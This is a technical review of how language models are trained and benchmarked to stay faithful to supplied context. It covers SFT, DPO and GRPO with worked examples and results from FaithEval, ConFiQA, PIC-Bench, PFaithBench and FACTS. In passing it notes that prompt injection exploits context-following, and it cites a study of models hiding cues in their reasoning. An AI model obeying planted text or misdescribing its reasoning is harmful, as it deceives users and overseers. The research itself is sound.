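# Training language models to stay consistent with their context: methods, benchmarks and evidence of transfer

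## What it means for an output to contradict its context

A language model's context is everything it reads before it answers, including instructions, documents, code and the earlier turns of a conversation. Much of the practical use of these models depends on their keeping to that material. For example, a lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what that contract says, not what contracts generally say. Models still often depart from what they have read. Developers try to correct this mainly in post-training, the stage after pretraining on general text, in which they adjust a model using example answers, comparisons between answers, or rewards.

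Suppose a user pastes in a news report that Spain beat Argentina in the final of the 2026 World Cup and asks which country holds the title. A model whose training data ended in 2025 may well answer "Argentina", because that data included many sentences calling Argentina the world champions. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use this changed fact to explain why a prompt sometimes has to override what a model learned in training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) observed a failure of this kind in *Trusting Your Evidence*. They gave an early LLaMA model a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many the country had won, and the model answered "Two".

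"Argentina" in the first example both contradicts the document and is false, but an answer can have one of these faults without the other. Fouilhé and colleagues test models with prompts that state that London is Poland's capital and then ask which city is the capital. Here "Warsaw" is true but contradicts the context, while "London" is false but agrees with it. A test that scores answers only against real-world facts would therefore reward the same behaviour that caused the error in the World Cup example.

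Context faithfulness means answering in line with the supplied context. An output is context-inconsistent if it contradicts the context, or if it asserts something the context does not support when the task requires support. Tasks differ in whether they require support. A summary of an article may contain only what the article contains, but someone who shares an article and asks for further reading wants the model to go beyond it.

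The Polish prompt is a small example of a counterfactual context, a passage that researchers alter so that it states something false. Researchers use such passages because, when the document and the model's memory agree, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used.

### Four ways to fail

Plain contradiction is the easiest failure to recognize. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the mountain ranges there.

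A model can also ignore a relevant part of what it has read. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a passage that says the Great Wall of China was believed to be 8,850 kilometres long until a 2012 survey put it at 21,196 kilometres (13,171 miles). The question asked for the survey's figure and how it compared with the earlier one. With ordinary generation, the model answered 8,850 kilometres and did not mention the survey. Because that number appears in the passage, a crude check for words shared with the source would accept the answer. With one of the corrective methods in the same comparison, the model gave the length as "13,171 miles (8,850 kilometers)", combining the survey's figure in miles with the old estimate in kilometres.

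An output can also contain unsupported additions. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a news item reports that a Dr. Kim has published a paper on quantum computing, and the model's summary refers to "Dr. Kim from South Korea". Nothing in the item contradicts this, and it might be true, but the model added the detail because it associates the name with that country. Similarly, a model writing code might call a function that the surrounding project does not contain.

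The last failure is when a model stops using information given earlier. For example, a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation, and the model takes account of it for a while but suggests a walnut cake thirty turns later. Distance distinguishes this from simply ignoring a passage, since the model may have used the information correctly when it was recent. Huang and colleagues link forgotten instructions to long responses and to attention that concentrates on nearby words.

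Their survey sorts such errors on a different principle. It divides hallucination, the field's loose term for plausible but unfounded output, into factuality hallucination, which conflicts with the real world or cannot be verified against it, and faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the user's input or from the output's own logic. Faithfulness hallucination has three subtypes:

- Instruction inconsistency is an unintended departure from what the user asked. Told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, a model replies that the capital of France is Paris.
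- Context inconsistency is a conflict with the information supplied, as in the Nile summary.
- Logical inconsistency is a contradiction inside the output. A model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

The four failures do not map onto these categories one to one. Contradicting a document is context inconsistency, and adding unsupported claims fits in the same category. The survey also records older terms that separate the two: an intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the source, while an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. Ignoring or losing part of the context is instruction inconsistency if that part was an instruction and context inconsistency if it was a fact. Logical inconsistency mostly falls outside this report's subject, because the algebra error contradicts the model's own working and not anything the user provided. In a conversation,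 however, a model's reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so a later reply that contradicts it is context-inconsistent.

In this report, "faithfulness" means context faithfulness. The word is also used for whether a model's stated reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models write before an answer, accurately describes how the model reached that answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this second sense. It studies models that receive a question with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, appear to follow the cue, and do not mention it in their reasoning. A model could report a document perfectly and still misdescribe how it reached its answer, so evidence about one property is not evidence about the other.

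### When memory and context disagree

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers adjusted during training. The model learns facts because they help it predict its training text. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. New information is a common cause, as *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes, because the weights don't change after training ends.

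Fouilhé and colleagues adopt a classification that covers three kinds of conflict. Context can conflict with memory. There can also be conflict within the context, as when two retrieved documents disagree, and conflict within memory, which shows up when a model gives different answers to rephrasings of the same question. Faithfulness to context doesn't determine which of two disagreeing documents a model should believe.

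In the main kind of conflict, between the prompt and the model's memory, which one the output follows depends on the model and on the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on prompts that contradicted six kinds of fact, including capitals, official languages and company founders. On average, the models gave the memorized answer 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company founders. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often. In 17 of the 31 models, memorized answers were also more common for countries that are mentioned more often in text, but this effect was absent in the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

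Low figures of this kind can simply mean that a model doesn't know the fact being contradicted. When the researchers asked for the same facts with no contradiction in the prompt, the smaller models could not name the author of any of the books. Such a model follows a false statement about authorship because it has no stored answer that conflicts with it, so the result is little evidence of how it would treat a fact it knows. The figures also depend on wording. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that begins "Of course" changed reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. It therefore seems a mistake to describe a model's preference for context or memory as one fixed number.

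Following the context is not always right either. The same paper points to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material a model will read. A model that treated every planted sentence as true would be faithful to its context but easy to deceive. Training for context faithfulness therefore presupposes that the developer or user has judged the supplied material trustworthy.

Language models sometimes rely on memory over a document in their context, partly because the pretraining objective rewards correct prediction of the next token regardless of where the prediction came from. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* that no explicit objective teaches models to use both sources. They also cite earlier findings that models rely on memory for facts they hold with high confidence and on context for less familiar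 ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since almost every document that mentions Poland's capital gives it as Warsaw. A model therefore loses little by relying on its weights, and it gets little training in setting a well-known fact aside.

Kim and colleagues then trained models on data whose properties they controlled. The models learned to make sound use of both their context and their memory only when the data combined three properties: repetition of information within a document, a moderate amount of inconsistency within documents, and a skewed distribution in which some facts are much more frequent than others. People who clean training data usually try to remove these properties. The result also means that next-token training has no built-in bias towards memory and can teach a model to use its context if the training data are suitable.

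The pull towards nearby text has a similar origin. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. They took passages from news articles, government reports, meeting transcripts, book chapters and other documents, hid everything except the last few dozen tokens, and lengthened the visible part until the model confidently predicted the true next token. With LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75 to 80% of sequences, even in documents thousands of tokens long. They kept only tokens that the models could predict confidently from the full text, which may favour easy cases, and a second measure, based on the whole range of likely next tokens, showed a weaker version of the pattern. Still, if most tokens in training can be predicted from the last few sentences,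 training mostly teaches models to use those sentences. Only a small minority of tokens depend on a fact given forty pages earlier, but users often care about those tokens.

### Three ways to train a model towards its context

Most training experiments on this problem use one of three methods, or several in sequence. In the formulas below, x is the whole prompt (context and question), y is an answer of T tokens, and p is the probability that the model being trained assigns. Logarithms are natural.

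**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to reproduce example answers. For one example the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

SFT loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is the average surprise of the model at each token of the example. Take the World Cup prompt and let the example answer be the single token "Spain". If the model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 brings the loss down to 0.22.

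The formula has no term for wrong answers, so "Argentina" loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to one. The formula also doesn't measure how the model arrives at its answer. If a training document correctly states that Warsaw is Poland's capital, a model can lower its loss on that example from memory, without using the document. This is one reason to put counterfactual contexts in training data as well as in tests.

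**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** learns from pairs. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The older procedure used such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then ran reinforcement learning against its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that the language model can take the reward model's place. The method keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and scores each answer by how far training has moved its probability from the reference value:

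s(y) = log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

DPO loss = −log σ( β · s(y⁺) − β · s(y⁻) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its reference.

Suppose the preferred answer is "Spain", the rejected one is "Argentina", and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both scores are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. If training moves the probabilities to 0.60 for "Spain" and 0.20 for "Argentina", the scores become ln 2 = 0.693 and ln(1/3) = −1.099, a difference of 1.792. With β = 0.1, σ(0.179) is 0.545 and the loss falls to 0.608. With β = 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.342.

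The update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it weights each pair by how badly the current scores misorder it. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose instead that "Spain" falls by half, from 0.30 to 0.15, while "Argentina" falls twelvefold, from 0.60 to 0.05. The difference is again 1.792 and the loss is again 0.608, even though the correct answer has become less likely and other answers have gained the lost probability. Lowering the DPO loss therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but not necessarily more likely overall.

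**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning, and it needs no example answers. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics. For each prompt the model under training writes a group of G answers, and a checker gives each answer a reward r. The checker might be a program that compares the answer with the document's, or another language model acting as judge. The method then computes an advantage for each answer:

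Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Earlier reinforcement learning methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which avoids the computation needed to train a second model.

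Say the model answers the World Cup prompt four times, with "Spain" once and something else three times, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The deviations from it are 0.75 and three times −0.25, the average of their squares is 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. So the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about 1.73, and each of the others −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (A program that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, another common convention, would get 1.5 and −0.5.)

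If all four rewards are equal, whether the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward matches the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantages to 0, so the rewards contribute nothing to the model's update. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof of this and notes that only a separate penalty for drifting away from the reference model, if the trainer uses one, still has an effect.

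This is a problem for knowledge conflicts, because the stronger the model's memory, the less often GRPO has anything to reinforce. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of a unanimous group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and G is the group size. If a model with a firm memory followed the document only one time in twenty, about 81% of groups of four would be unanimous and therefore useless for training, as would 66% of groups of eight. With the 64 samples per question that DeepSeekMath used, the figure drops to about 4%, but this takes much more computation. SFT and DPO avoid the problem because their correct answers can come from outside the model.

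Two variants of GRPO change how it handles the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so the advantages in the example become 0.75 and −0.25, and very easy and very hard prompts no longer get extra weight from the division. DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

### Methods that leave the weights alone

Some remedies involve no training. Prompting changes the input, for instance by telling the model to answer only from the document, and its effect varies between tasks and models, as Zhang and colleagues note. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced, changes how the model picks each token. It computes the model's raw scores, or logits, once with the context and once without, and chooses from

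softmax[ (1 + α) · logit with context − α · logit without context ]

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and a larger α favours the context more. If "Two" scores 3 and "Three" scores 2.5 with the Argentina document, and 4 and 1 without it, then α = 1 gives 2 for "Two" and 4 for "Three", and the document wins. On questions whose source documents contained a substituted answer, this raised the share of exactly matching answers from LLaMA-30B from 9.6% to 37.7%. Steering acts further inside the model, on the activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes methods that shift activations along a direction associated with some behaviour, and *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) rescales the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that carry information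 from one part of the text to another.

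## Benchmark measurements: how often models depart from their context

To tell whether any remedy works, researchers need to measure how often a model departs from its context. Several benchmarks do this, but their results are not interchangeable because the benchmarks differ in how they construct items, what they treat as an error, and whether a program or another language model grades the answers. Most of them edit a passage so that the answer in the text differs from the answer a model would give from memory.

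### Passages with missing, conflicting or false evidence

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) made about 4,900 items by editing passages in three ways. For the 2,400 unanswerable items, they had a language model rewrite passages from ten existing question-answering datasets to remove the evidence for the answer. The question in one item is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took public transport in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015, so the correct response is "unknown".

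The 1,500 inconsistent items pair the original passage with a second one that supports a different answer. In one item, one document says the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker, another says it is named William Shakespeare, and the model should reply "conflict". The 1,000 counterfactual items come from multiple-choice school science questions. A language model wrote several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong option, such as the claim that a branch floats on water because wood is magnetic, and that option then counted as the correct answer.

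A second language model checked that each new passage supported the intended answer and no other. Three crowd workers also judged each of the inconsistent items, which are the hardest to validate, and a majority decided whether it stayed. For the counterfactual items, a program confirmed that the words of the answer appeared in the passage.

A string search counts a response as correct if it mentions the expected answer. For the first two tasks, a looser score also accepts phrases close in meaning to "unknown" or "conflict". The prompts include instructions to use only the context and to reply "unknown" or "conflict" where that applies.

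Ming and colleagues tested 18 chat models available in September 2024. Every model did worse on the unanswerable passages than on the originals, by between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. On inconsistent passages, the GPT-4 models averaged 89% and the Phi-3 models under 6%. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage, but when given a counterfactual passage, it chose the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a subset of the same items, so obscure writing does not explain the result. These models are now old and their scores are mostly of historical interest, but a good score on ordinary passages is probably still a poor guide to the score on altered ones.

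The warnings also lowered accuracy on sound contexts, offsetting some of their gains on damaged ones. When the researchers added the "conflict" instruction to prompts whose passages contained no conflict, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built the ConFiQA benchmark from about 30,000 single facts in Wikidata, a public database. They chose entities with popular Wikipedia pages so that models would probably know the facts. GPT-4 wrote an accurate description containing each fact. The researchers then made the fact false by replacing the key entity, including all its aliases, with another of the same type.

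ConFiQA has three parts with 6,000 questions each. A QA question depends on one fact, which the passage states incorrectly. An MR (multi-hop reasoning) question depends on a chain of two to four facts, one of which the passage states incorrectly. In an MC (multi-conflicts) question, every fact in the chain is stated incorrectly. One MC question asks for the head of state of the country where the English footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the context, Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The faithful answer is therefore Komšić, while a model working from memory would answer Charles III.

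A program counts a response as faithful if it contains the false answer and neither negates it nor also gives the true one. On the QA part, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the faithful answer 61.5% of the time, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 35.8%, Qwen2-7B-Instruct 24.0% and GPT-4o 12.1%. GPT-4o's figure dropped to 8.1% on MR and 1.6% on MC. Bi and colleagues conclude that more advanced models rely more on their memory. Fouilhé and colleagues similarly found that larger models give memorized answers more often.

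It doesn't fully explain the MC result, though. GPT-4o gave the real-world answer to only 30.3% of those questions, so about two thirds of its responses matched neither answer. Some may have objected to the false premises, and others may have followed them for only part of the chain, perhaps by accepting that Moore was American and then naming the real president. The published scores don't separate these cases.

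ConFiQA also reports exact match, the share of responses identical to the reference answer. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.5% on the QA part, against 61.5% on the more lenient count. When the prompt asked about the opinion in the passage and instructed the model to follow the passage, the lenient count rose to 77.3% and exact match to 54.7%. Most of the rise in exact match must come from shorter answers, since the model was already giving the right answer inside a sentence. A difference in exact match between two training methods may therefore reflect how tersely the models write.

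### Long answers held to a list of claims

Short answers are easy to mark, but people often ask for longer text. PIC-Bench, from *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025), tests longer text with about 1,200 prompts across eight writing tasks, including biographies, summaries and answers to questions from Reddit. Each prompt includes a list of short, self-contained claims, and the model may assert only what is on the list.

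In six of the tasks, the full setting, the model must also use every claim. In the other two, the partial setting, it may pick the relevant ones. To grade a response, one language model splits it into claims and another checks whether each has the same meaning as a claim on the list. Precision is the share of the response's claims that the list supports, and recall is the share of the list that appears in the response. The partial setting uses precision alone. The full setting uses F1, which combines the two:

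F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the list has 20 claims and the model writes a biography with 20 claims, 18 of which match different items on the list. The biography then has two invented claims and two omissions, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. A careful editor would reject a biography with that many errors. GPT-4o averaged close to this score, at 90.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.1%.

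He and colleagues also count perfect responses, which made up 27.9% of GPT-4o's outputs in the full setting, the highest share among the existing models they tested. They conclude that leading models still hallucinate in over 70% of outputs. This figure includes omissions, so a response that adds nothing unsupported but leaves out one claim in 50 still counts as a hallucination. In the partial setting, where only additions count, 67.7% of GPT-4o's outputs were perfect, so about one in three contained unsupported claims.

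The perfect-response count is also very sensitive to mistakes by the checking model. The lists for one of the biography tasks average about 50 claims. If the checking model wrongly rejected 1% of valid claims, it would mark about 40% of flawless 50-claim responses as imperfect (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395).

A model could get full marks on PIC-Bench by copying out the list. He and colleagues tried this and had a separate evaluator model rate how well the copies followed the instructions. The copies averaged 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.75 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. PIC-Bench scores therefore need a second measure, especially after training that rewards high PIC-Bench scores.

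### The same question with and without the evidence

FaithEval and ConFiQA score each response by itself, so neither shows whether a model answers only when its context contains the evidence. A model that always replied "unknown" would get a perfect score on FaithEval's unanswerable items, and ConFiQA wouldn't penalize a model that never did. Comparing scores across the tests doesn't show this either, because the questions differ as well as the contexts. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with PFaithBench, a benchmark that uses every question twice, with two different contexts. The sufficient context contains the evidence for the answer, and the insufficient one lacks it but otherwise differs as little as possible.

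One question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The sufficient passage, on private schooling in the United States, dates compulsory education in Massachusetts to 1852. The insufficient version ends that sentence at "compulsory education" and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, including a list of Supreme Court cases with their dates. The model should answer 1852 when given the sufficient passage and "I don't know" when given the insufficient one.

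The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs in four parts:

- The multi-hop part has 1,000 questions that need facts from several passages. To make a context insufficient, the researchers replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one.
- The single-hop part has 762 questions, including the one about Massachusetts. Qwen3-32B rewrote the passages to remove the evidence.
- Two further parts use the same 791 questions from ConFiQA, once with true passages and once with counterfactual ones. Each version has its own insufficient context.

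Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten passages and rejected roughly a fifth to a quarter of them, which suggests that a language model asked to delete evidence often leaves some behind. Another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grades each response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

Write y⁺ for the response to the sufficient context and y⁻ for the response to the insufficient one. The main measures are then:

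- Over-answering is the share of questions on which y⁻ is an answer of any kind, right or wrong.
- Over-abstention is the share on which y⁺ is an abstention.
- Decision accuracy is the share on which the model answers with the evidence, rightly or wrongly, and abstains without it.
- Strict accuracy is the share on which y⁺ is correct and y⁻ is an abstention.

On the multi-hop part, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 73.8% of the questions correctly with sufficient context and abstained on 43.4% with insufficient context, but it did both on only 30.0%. Its decision accuracy was 37.7% and its over-abstention was 6.5%. Because this part has 1,000 questions, these figures are enough to fill in the whole table.

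| With the evidence | Abstained without it | Answered without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 438 | 738 |
| Wrong | 77 | 120 | 197 |
| Abstained | 57 | 8 | 65 |
| Total | 434 | 566 | 1,000 |

The model abstained on 434 questions without the evidence and only 65 with it, so it does react to missing evidence. But of the 738 questions it answered correctly with the evidence, it still answered 438 after the evidence was removed. On those 438, a correct answer does little to show that the model was relying on the passage. The 77 questions in the second row show a different fault. The model was right to answer with the evidence and abstain without it, but it misread the passage.

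The two separate scores, 73.8% and 43.4%, don't determine the strict accuracy, which could have been anywhere from 17.2%, if the two successes overlapped as little as possible, to 43.4%. The actual figure of 30.0% is close to the product of the two scores, 32.0%, so it is not very surprising for this model. The stronger argument for pairs is that the question stays fixed, so a difference in difficulty between two sets of questions can't explain the gap. Chance does play a part, because the researchers sampled responses at a temperature of 1.0, which means the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

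Most models on the benchmark err towards answering rather than abstaining. Zhang and colleagues count 35 of 39, but the averages in their results give 34. The other five, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B with thinking off, Phi-3-mini and the two Olmo models, err towards abstaining, two of them by less than two percentage points. The total of 39 counts twelve Qwen models twice, with thinking mode on and off, so it covers 27 sets of weights, all from open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Among the models that err towards answering, Llama-3.1-8B over-answered on 48.7% of questions and over-abstained on 8.7%, averaged over the benchmark's four parts. The clearest exception to the pattern, Olmo-3-7B, over-answered on 12.2% and over-abstained on 48.4%.

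Some of the extra answers come from memory. Zhang and colleagues define leakage as giving the correct answer without the evidence, and they find that it grows with model size in most model families. Leakage can grow even while over-answering falls. Llama-3.1-70B over-answered less often than Llama-3.1-8B (29.2% against 48.7%), but larger models have memorized more facts, so their unsupported answers are more often correct.

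But leakage accounts for only part of over-answering. When the context was insufficient, the Llama models answered 36.4% of the time on average and answered correctly 14.7% of the time, so about 60% of their unsupported answers were wrong. For the Qwen3.5 models with thinking on, about 85% were wrong. Leakage is an imprecise measure of memory. It includes lucky guesses, which are likely on questions with two options, and excludes outdated memories. It also excludes nearly all recalled answers in the counterfactual part, where the reference answer is false and a model that recalls the truth counts as wrong.

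### What thinking mode does to the Qwen scores

The Qwen models have a thinking mode, which users can switch on or off, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Switching it on made ten of the twelve Qwen models Zhang and colleagues tested worse at noticing that evidence was missing. The table gives averages over the four parts for five of them, in percent, with thinking off and then on.

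| Model | Over-answering | Correct with sufficient context | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4 → 41.2 | 64.2 → 76.3 | 50.6 → 45.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.8 → 56.4 | 78.2 → 79.6 | 51.7 → 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1 → 17.3 | 79.5 → 78.4 | 52.5 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.4 → 53.5 | 78.8 → 77.6 | 53.8 → 34.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9 → 56.6 | 78.5 → 81.4 | 55.2 → 33.8 |

Thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B, a model from April 2026, by three points when the evidence was present, but doubled how often it answered when the evidence was missing. A benchmark with only answerable questions would have shown only the improvement. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception. With thinking on, it had the highest strict accuracy of any model in the study, so thinking does not necessarily make over-answering worse.

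Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may cause over-answering in general. Such training usually gives an abstention the same reward as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. The explanation is plausible, but these results are not a test of it, because the models differ in many other ways and the study did not compare any one model before and after this training. The explanation also doesn't account for Qwen3.5-9B.

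In FaithEval, Ming and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step improved their scores on unanswerable and inconsistent passages. This seems to conflict with the PFaithBench result, but both can be true because the two benchmarks made different comparisons. FaithEval compared direct answers with short explanations written on request. PFaithBench asks every model for step-by-step reasoning, even with thinking off, so it compares a little requested reasoning with the much longer reasoning that developers train into models.

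### Frontier models on document-grounded tests

The figures for the largest commercial models come mostly from public leaderboards. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding in December 2024 with 1,719 examples, each containing a system instruction, a document and a user request that the model should fulfil using the document. Judge models first disqualify responses that do not adequately address the request, which prevents a model from scoring well with safe but useless replies. They then decide whether the document fully supports each remaining response. In the original version, the judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and the final score averaged their verdicts. Using judges from three companies reduces the effect of any bias a judge has towards its own developer's models.

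Google DeepMind (2025) released a second version in December 2025 as one of four tests in a larger suite, for which Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, hosts the leaderboard. Another test in the suite, labelled Parametric, covers factual questions that models answer from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which describes the suite, gives these scores in percent:

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Whole suite |
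|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 68.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 51.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 52.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro led the suite overall. Compared with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 13 points higher on questions answered from memory but five points lower on grounding, which measures how well a model keeps to a document. The 95% confidence intervals for the two grounding scores do not overlap. Other models' results also suggest that knowing facts and keeping to a document are separate abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly on questions from memory and well on grounding, while o3 did the reverse. The overall ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to summarize contracts.

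By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. That is about two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at launch, which had a two-point margin of error. Developers have since released newer models, so these numbers describe the frontier in early 2026.

Vectara, which sells retrieval-augmented generation (fetching documents for a model to answer from), runs a narrower leaderboard. Each model summarizes a set of articles that Vectara keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores every summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard also reports an answer rate, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to summarize difficult articles. It doesn't penalize a summary that is accurate but leaves out the main point.

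Results like these depend heavily on the detector. If it misses some kinds of error more than others, a model that makes mostly those errors will rank too high. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) describes how Vectara has tracked hallucination rates with the detector HHEM since 2023. Because current detectors have limitations, the paper introduces an alternative called FaithJudge, a language model that is given examples of hallucinations labelled by people before it grades a new response.

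Neither leaderboard can show which part of a model's training produced its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro may differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and rewards, and Google has not published versions that change only one of these. It is also unclear what kind of failure causes a low FACTS score. The 36.2% for o3 could reflect many unsupported claims, or many responses that the judges disqualified as inadequate before checking for support.

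### Rewarding obedience to false text

A model scores highest on tests with counterfactual passages by repeating whatever it reads. The most extreme case is a variant of a PIC-Bench task. The original task supplies true claims about a famous person and asks for a biography. The variant swaps in another famous name, so the model must write, for instance, that Oscar Wilde was the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 94.0% on the true biographies to 74.6% on the altered ones, Llama-3.1-8B's from 83.5% to 23.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 93.1% to 1.0%.

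He and colleagues found that Claude consistently refused to write the false biographies. On the two tasks with real documents, it had a precision of 86.2%, higher than any open model in the comparison. Its 1.0% score is therefore very weak evidence of how it would treat an accurate report. Refusing is a failure if the user is a novelist who asked for an alternative history, but it could be the most useful response if the user has pasted in a corrupted file, and the score is the same in both cases.

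The implausibility of such passages also matters. He et al. connect their result to earlier research in which models followed a context less the further it was from their prior beliefs. In practice, a document that conflicts with a model's memory is often plausible and just newer, like the World Cup report. Failure rates on passages with swapped names or magnetic wood therefore probably overstate how often models reject ordinary updates.

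Models still often depart from counterfactual passages. In PFaithBench, Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.5% of the ConFiQA questions correctly with true passages and 29.6% with counterfactual ones. None of the 39 entries, some of them from 2026, exceeded 54.2% on the counterfactual version. Since the questions are identical, the false content must account for most of the drop. But training a model to score 100% on the counterfactual version might also make it easier to deceive with planted text.

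### When the graders disagree

Suppose a model receives the insufficient passage about Massachusetts and replies: "The passage does not give the year, but it was 1852." PFaithBench instructs its judge to treat a concrete answer after a disclaimer as an answer, so this counts as over-answering. A string search for phrases that admit ignorance could count it as an abstention. Many users would prefer this reply to "1852" or "I don't know" alone because it separates what the document contains from what the model remembers, but none of these benchmarks gives credit for that distinction.

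String matching also causes cruder errors. FaithEval accepts any response that contains the expected word, so "There is no conflict between these documents" would pass on an item where the correct answer is "conflict". For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each model's scores under strict and loose matching differed by less than one point on unanswerable passages. The choice of phrases therefore mattered little for those two models, but both versions would make this kind of error because both search for strings.

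A language model used as a judge can read the whole sentence, but its verdict depends on the text it is given. The PFaithBench judge is given the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the context, so it can't tell when the passage also supports a second answer, or when a supposedly insufficient passage contains a clue the human checkers overlooked. The judges for FACTS do compare the response with the document, which is a harder task with more room for error. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the grading if they were scored on different benchmarks, or on the same benchmark with different judges.

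These tests also share a narrow format of one prompt, written in ordinary prose, and one response. A model could do well on all of them and still contradict what a user told it thirty turns ago, or call a function that a code repository doesn't contain.

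## Measurements during training: how ordinary instruction tuning changes the use of context

Most models go through general instruction tuning before any training specifically for context faithfulness. Instruction tuning is SFT on a large, varied collection of requests and good responses. Many of the requests come with a document, so one would expect models to learn to use context. Several groups have checked this by examining copies of a model saved during instruction tuning, called checkpoints, or by comparing models before and after it.

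Checkpoints from one training run share their size and pretraining, so neither can explain a change between them. But the model sees thousands of examples of many kinds between checkpoints, so the timing of a change doesn't show which examples caused it. To find out, researchers need a second run in which they change only the data.

### Context reliance rises and then falls

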